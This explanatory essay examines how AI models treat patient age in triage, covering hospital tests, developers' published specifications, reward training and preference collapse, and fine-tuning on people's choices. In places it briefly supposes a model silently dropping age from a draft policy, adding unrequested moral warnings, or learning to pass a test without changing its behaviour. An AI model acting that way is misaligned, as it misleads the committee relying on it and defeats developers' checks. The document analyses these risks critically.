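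The newest models in any of these studies date from spring 2026, and developers have released stronger ones since. A hospital would do better to test the model it plans to use, which takes an afternoon. It could start with A and B as they are, then give A an illness that leaves ten years at a quality weight of 0.8, so that both patients would gain 8 QALYs. It should use a new conversation for each run, offer a lottery as an option, and put B first in half the runs. If the model used only QALYs and chose at random when they were equal, it would have about a one-in-a-million chance of picking A in all 20 runs. A model that picked A every time would almost certainly be counting age itself, or something it associates with age.

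The hospital could then ask the same model, without mentioning age, to draft a triage rule, and apply the draft to both versions of the case. If the model always picked A but its draft would choose between A and B by lottery, the committee can ask it to explain the difference before adopting either approach.

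## How training settles what a model does

A model that picks A every time but drafts a rule that doesn't mention age may have learned the two answers at different stages of its training. Language models first learn to predict enormous amounts of text, including hospital policies, philosophers' arguments about fair innings and news stories about children who need transplants. The developer chooses these texts but can't easily control what the model learns from them about age. The developer then uses written rules, example answers, ratings and further training to change how the model responds. A hospital that deploys the model can add its own instructions.

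### The written rules

A behaviour specification, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, is a developer's written statement of how its model should behave. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change, and staff from several departments approve the final text, according to the company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). Patients and hospitals have no vote, though OpenAI collects public comments. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025) describes pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed some proposed rules and the models' behaviour.

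OpenAI last revised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that the model can now take a side when asked, but should otherwise approach questions objectively. That allows open reasoning about age, including a recommendation if the committee asks for one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage from the revision warning that a model undermines people's agency if it "privately decides" what they really want. A model comes close to doing this if it silently drops age from the draft because it thinks the committee would be better off not considering it.

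The version that OpenAI (2025) published on 27 October barred models from discriminating by protected traits unless the law and the context warranted it. Mowshowitz, who compared the 2026 revision with the text it replaced, considers the two similar in practice. The exception matters for B because an age tiebreaker might be lawful in Birmingham, but the rule doesn't settle whether the committee's reasons for it are good enough.

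OpenAI has some rules that neither a hospital nor a doctor can override, including one against breaking the law. That gives a model grounds to refuse if an English hospital asks it to put C behind A because C is disabled. B's case is less clear, since the hospital may be able to justify using age. OpenAI has also moved away from flat refusals. Its *Model Release Notes* (2026) record a change in September 2025 to "safe completion", which means giving as much help as safety allows.

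OpenAI is wary of unrequested moral commentary. In one of its published examples, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The approved answer provides the plan, while an answer that starts with ethical questions breaks the rules. Someone rating answers might mark down a warning about age for the same reason. But the cases differ because the tobacco user knows that smoking is harmful, whereas the committee may not have noticed the age tiebreaker in its draft.

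*Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026 for its Claude models, relies more on judgement and less on fixed rules. It sets a few absolute limits, such as a ban on helping to make biological weapons, but in most decisions it leaves Claude to weigh values such as fairness and equality. It also bars businesses that deploy Claude from using it for "illegal discrimination based on protected characteristics" against their users. In a hospital the user is probably a doctor, so this protection does little for B, and B would depend on how Claude weighs harm to third parties.

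Anthropic wants Claude to give balanced information on divisive questions and generally not to volunteer an opinion, and Claude may decline to share its view even when asked. A committee that wants to know which of two drafts is better might therefore get a recommendation from OpenAI's model and only the arguments from Anthropic's. Anthropic also sees real downsides to excessive caution, and wants Claude to be open about declining instead of quietly giving a weaker answer. Claude would arguably break that rule if it left age out of the draft without saying so.

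Claude's constitution has no rule on age in triage. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) lists changes on context, oversight, human agency and social norms, but none on who should get a scarce good. General wording about fairness has to cover the committee's request, so a model's answer depends a lot on the people who turn that wording into examples and ratings.

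### Example answers and ratings

Developers train a model to imitate example answers, which staff, contractors or another model may write. Whoever writes the example answer to "Draft a triage rule for our last bed" decides whether it mentions age. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses the constitution to produce some of this material.

Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Model Spec are too easy because several principles lead to the same answer. Refusing to rank patients by race is easy in the same way. A model could learn from it to avoid racial preference, to avoid using any protected characteristic, or to avoid ranking patients at all. To teach the intended lesson, a developer needs examples like B, where these lessons lead to different answers.

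Raters then compare pairs of answers. Human raters follow the developer's instructions but also use their own judgement. AI raters compare answers against written principles. One principle Anthropic (2023) published is to choose the answer that most respects "universal equality, fair treatment, and protection against discrimination". An AI rater following this principle would probably favour a draft that leaves age out. It could also favour the tiebreaker, if it took equality to mean an equal chance of a full life. The developer can influence the result by choosing the raters and what to tell them.

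### How a majority becomes near-unanimity

Suppose 70 per cent of raters prefer the draft without age and 30 per cent prefer the one with a tiebreaker. Developers commonly turn such comparisons into scores, called rewards, with the Bradley-Terry model:

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

P is the chance that a rater prefers the age-blind draft, r₁ is that draft's reward, r₂ is the reward for the draft with the tiebreaker, and e is about 2.718. The equation can be rearranged to give the gap between the rewards:

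r₁ − r₂ = ln(P ÷ (1 − P)) = ln(0.7 ÷ 0.3) ≈ 0.85

Here ln is the natural logarithm. If the raters had split evenly, the gap would be zero.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes many answers, a second model trained on the ratings scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Left unchecked, this can produce strange text that happens to score well. Developers therefore often subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and a number called β sets the size of the penalty. The best balance between reward and penalty is:

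π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(r(y) ÷ β)

In this formula, π(y) is the chance that the trained model gives answer y, π₀(y) is the chance that it gave that answer before this training, and r(y) is the answer's reward. Here exp means e raised to the power in brackets, and ∝ means "is proportional to", so the results must be scaled to add up to 1. Developers call this set of chances the model's policy.

With only two drafts to choose from, the odds of the age-blind one are:

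odds after training = odds before × exp((r₁ − r₂) ÷ β)

If the model was equally likely to write either draft before training, it writes the age-blind draft this often afterwards:

| β | If 55% of raters prefer it | If 70% of raters prefer it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 84% |
| 0.2 | 73% | 98.6% |
| 0.1 | 88% | 99.98% |

When β is 1, the model reproduces the raters' split, so about 60 of 200 hospitals would get a tiebreaker. When β is 0.1, the gap of 0.85 becomes 8.5, and the model writes a tiebreaker about once in 4,800 drafts. All 200 hospitals would then almost certainly get the same rule, even though nearly a third of the raters preferred the other one. Xiao and colleagues (2024) call this effect "preference collapse".

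The starting model matters less as β falls. Suppose it included a tiebreaker in nine out of ten drafts. After training, the model would still do so in about 79 per cent of drafts if β were 1, but in only 0.2 per cent if β were 0.1.

Engineers may choose β to keep the model's writing sensible, without thinking about age, so the minority's view can disappear without anyone deciding that it should. The formula also produces the same reward gap whether 100 raters are each 70 per cent sure of one answer, or 70 are certain of it and 30 are certain of the other, though only the second group is divided.

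For factual questions this loss of variety is useful. If 30 per cent of raters wrongly think British law bans every use of age, a model shouldn't repeat their mistake to three hospitals in ten. But the same method also treats a minority view about fair innings as if it were an error.

These percentages describe an ideal result that real training usually doesn't reach. The scoring model also learns from comparisons on many other subjects, which can widen or narrow the gap. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so a published value of β means little without the scale of the rewards. The calculation shows how training could have produced the near-uniform answers researchers found in the kidney tests, but can't show that it did.

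### What the hospital can change

A hospital that builds its own service on a model can decide some questions the developer left open. OpenAI ranks its fixed rules first, then instructions from the business deploying the model, then the user's requests. Default guidelines come last, and the model can drop them when the context calls for it. If the hospital tells the model never to use age, a doctor shouldn't be able to reverse that by asking. The model should also follow a hospital's instruction to apply White and Lo's life stages, unless a fixed rule forbids it. A committee that uses ChatGPT directly gets OpenAI's defaults unless it asks for something else.

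OpenAI also lets a business override the default of objectivity if it does so explicitly, so a hospital could tell its patient chatbot to present only the case for the hospital's own policy. B's daughter might then read a good defence of the age tiebreaker and never learn that Harris came to reject it. She might not know about the instruction either, since users often can't see what a business has told the model. A hospital that publishes its triage rule should publish these instructions with it.

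### How closely models follow the rules

OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't fully follow the Model Spec. Training can lag behind revisions to the Spec or accidentally teach the wrong behaviour, and no set of examples covers every situation. A model can also give the right answer in training for the wrong reason, and then go wrong when the situation changes. In March 2026, OpenAI released a set of tests that checks as many of its rules as possible with a few examples each. OpenAI reports broad improvement over time, but older models look slightly worse because it measured them against newer rules.

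Outside OpenAI, *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) checked 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements from the developers' own guidelines and found gaps in compliance of up to 20 per cent. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) used more than 300,000 requests that forced a choice between two values, such as fairness and business success. Twelve models differed substantially in their responses to over 70,000 of them. OpenAI's models broke the Model Spec 5 to 13 times as often on requests where the twelve models disagreed sharply.

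Sharp disagreement often pointed to a rule that was vague or conflicted with another. The committee's request has both problems, because "fairness" might mean ignoring age or giving everyone a chance to grow old. A good overall compliance score is therefore weak evidence about what a model will do with B. Both studies used models that their developers have since replaced, but more capable models don't make an ambiguous rule clearer.

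### Teaching a model from people's choices

A developer could train a model on people's decisions instead of writing a rule about age. Dickerson and colleagues tried this with 132 people, each of whom had made 40 choices of the same kind as the 14 in the kidney tests. They used each person's first 30 choices for fine-tuning, 3,960 examples in all, and kept the last 10 for testing. They trained four fairly small open models by adjusting a small set of added parameters, which takes little compute and leaves the original model unchanged.

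| Model | Correct before training | Correct after | Before, with a coin-flip option | After, with a coin-flip option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-14B | 58.03% | 76.67% | 45.23% | 65.83% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56.89% | 73.64% | 45.91% | 59.39% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 56.06% | 72.12% | 41.36% | 56.39% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 54.32% | 69.32% | 40.91% | 57.35% |
| Decision tree | n/a | 77.56% | n/a | 64.40% |

Qwen predicted about 766 of the 1,320 test choices correctly before training and 1,012 afterwards. The models also came closer to people's average preferences about drinking and dependents. A hospital could probably afford to train a model on its own committee's past decisions, but the model would then copy that committee's habits, good or bad.

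The decision tree, a simple program that sorts cases using a series of yes-or-no questions about the patients, did about as well as Qwen. The tree has no knowledge of medicine or ethics, so Qwen's score doesn't show whether the model understood why people chose as they did. Some of the remaining errors may be unavoidable, because people disagree about the same patients and the case descriptions didn't identify who was choosing.

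Training taught the models to express indecision, but mostly in the wrong cases. None of them flipped a coin before fine-tuning. They often did afterwards, but in more than 60 per cent of those cases the person had picked a patient. When the person had flipped a coin, the models did not do so more than 75 per cent of the time. A committee using such a model could get an undecided answer on a case most people would find easy, and a firm answer on one where people would hesitate.

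Judging a model by its accuracy can also hide disagreement among people. Suppose 70 per cent of people choose the younger of two patients. A model that always picks the younger one predicts 70 per cent of their choices correctly. A model that picks the younger patient 70 per cent of the time, as people do, gets only 58 per cent right (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). A developer who selects the more accurate model will get the one that never makes the minority's choice. Dickerson and colleagues suggest training models to match the spread of people's choices instead.

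### Training against bias

Developers also train and instruct models not to discriminate, which could make them ignore differences that matter. Wang, Phan and colleagues point out in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025) that the right answer sometimes depends on the group a person belongs to. American law, for example, requires men but not women to register for a possible military draft, so a model that treats the sexes identically gets the law wrong.

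Wang and colleagues put about 16,000 questions to ten models. Some questions called for treating two groups differently and others for treating them the same. One score measured how often a model recognised a difference that mattered, and the other measured how often the distinctions it drew were right. Models that did very well on older bias tests could do poorly on these measures, because most older tests reward treating everyone alike. Common ways of reducing bias could also make a model less likely to recognise relevant differences. Much of this evidence comes from instructing models to avoid bias, so it's only indirect evidence about training.

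Their distinction between descriptive and normative questions is useful for the committee. A descriptive question has a factual answer. If a doctor asks for B's APACHE II score and the model leaves out the 6 points for being 75, the score is wrong. Whether B should come after A is a normative question, whose answer depends on values. Somebody has to decide which answer counts as correct before testing a model on that question, and a developer who marks every unequal answer as biased has already sided with Harris.

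### Whether rules about race and sex reach age

A model trained not to favour one race might also avoid favouring one age group. Lists of protected characteristics usually include both race and age, and a model could learn to avoid everything on the list without learning the reasons. But its training data also includes a great deal of text in which people grieve more for the young, which may lead it to favour younger people.

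The limited evidence suggests that the lesson doesn't spread evenly. In the test by Tamkin and colleagues, Claude 2.0 tended to favour women and non-white applicants but disfavoured people over 60. The models that Gibson and colleagues tested responded to patients' age but not to their sex. Neither result isolates the effect of training. The models may have learned from ordinary text to treat age differently, or their developers may have trained them on age separately.

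In a cleaner experiment, researchers would train one copy of an open model on examples that reject racial and sexual preference without mentioning age, and another copy on unrelated examples of similar length. They would then give both copies the case in which A and B each gain 8 QALYs. If the first copy chose a lottery more often, the rule would have spread to age. Researchers should also ask both copies to explain fair innings and calculate an APACHE II score, because a model that became fairer to B might become less useful for these tasks.

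### What developers could do differently

One remedy for preference collapse is to preserve the spread of raters' views, for example by keeping β near 1 or training directly on how people's answers divide. But if the model still wrote only one draft per hospital, chance would decide which 60 hospitals in the earlier example got a tiebreaker and which 140 didn't. It would be better to train the model to include both drafts in the same answer, in line with Overton pluralism. Raters would then have to reward answers containing a view they reject, and the developer would still have to decide whose views count. The 132 people in the kidney study are too few to represent one country, let alone every country where people use the model.

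A developer could also write different rules for different situations. A rule about age might read:

> Explain the arguments about age to anyone who asks. When helping to write a policy, offer drafts with and without an age criterion. When choosing between real patients, apply only the hospital's published rule, and say so if there isn't one.

This would give raters much clearer guidance than a general ban on unfair discrimination. But a model rarely knows its user's full situation, including whether the patients are real. The developer would also need similar rules for disability, parenthood, past drinking and many other criteria. A long list of exceptions is hard to keep consistent, and a model may follow it less well than a short principle.

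The developer can publish whatever rule it adopts. OpenAI argues that a public specification helps people tell whether a behaviour is deliberate or a fault. A general promise of fairness is little help here, because if a model leaves age out of a triage draft, nobody outside the company can tell whether it was meant to. A published example using patients like A and B would show what the developer intended, and would give disability organisations, older people's charities and doctors a specific rule to challenge. It would also expose the developer to criticism from people who disagree with the rule, so a company might prefer vague wording. Publishing the rule also doesn't guarantee that the model follows it.

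To check that, the developer can run the same kind of paired test as a hospital, changing only the patient's age. The difficult part is deciding what counts as a pass. Following Wang and colleagues, the developer should include pairs in which the answer ought to change with age, such as a request for an APACHE II score, and pairs in which it ought to stay the same, such as a request to explain a patient's right to complain. For decisions about the last bed, the developer could check that the model applies whichever criterion the hospital has chosen. If the developer later trains the model on these pairs, it will need new ones for testing, because the model may have learned to pass the test without changing how it handles cases worded differently.
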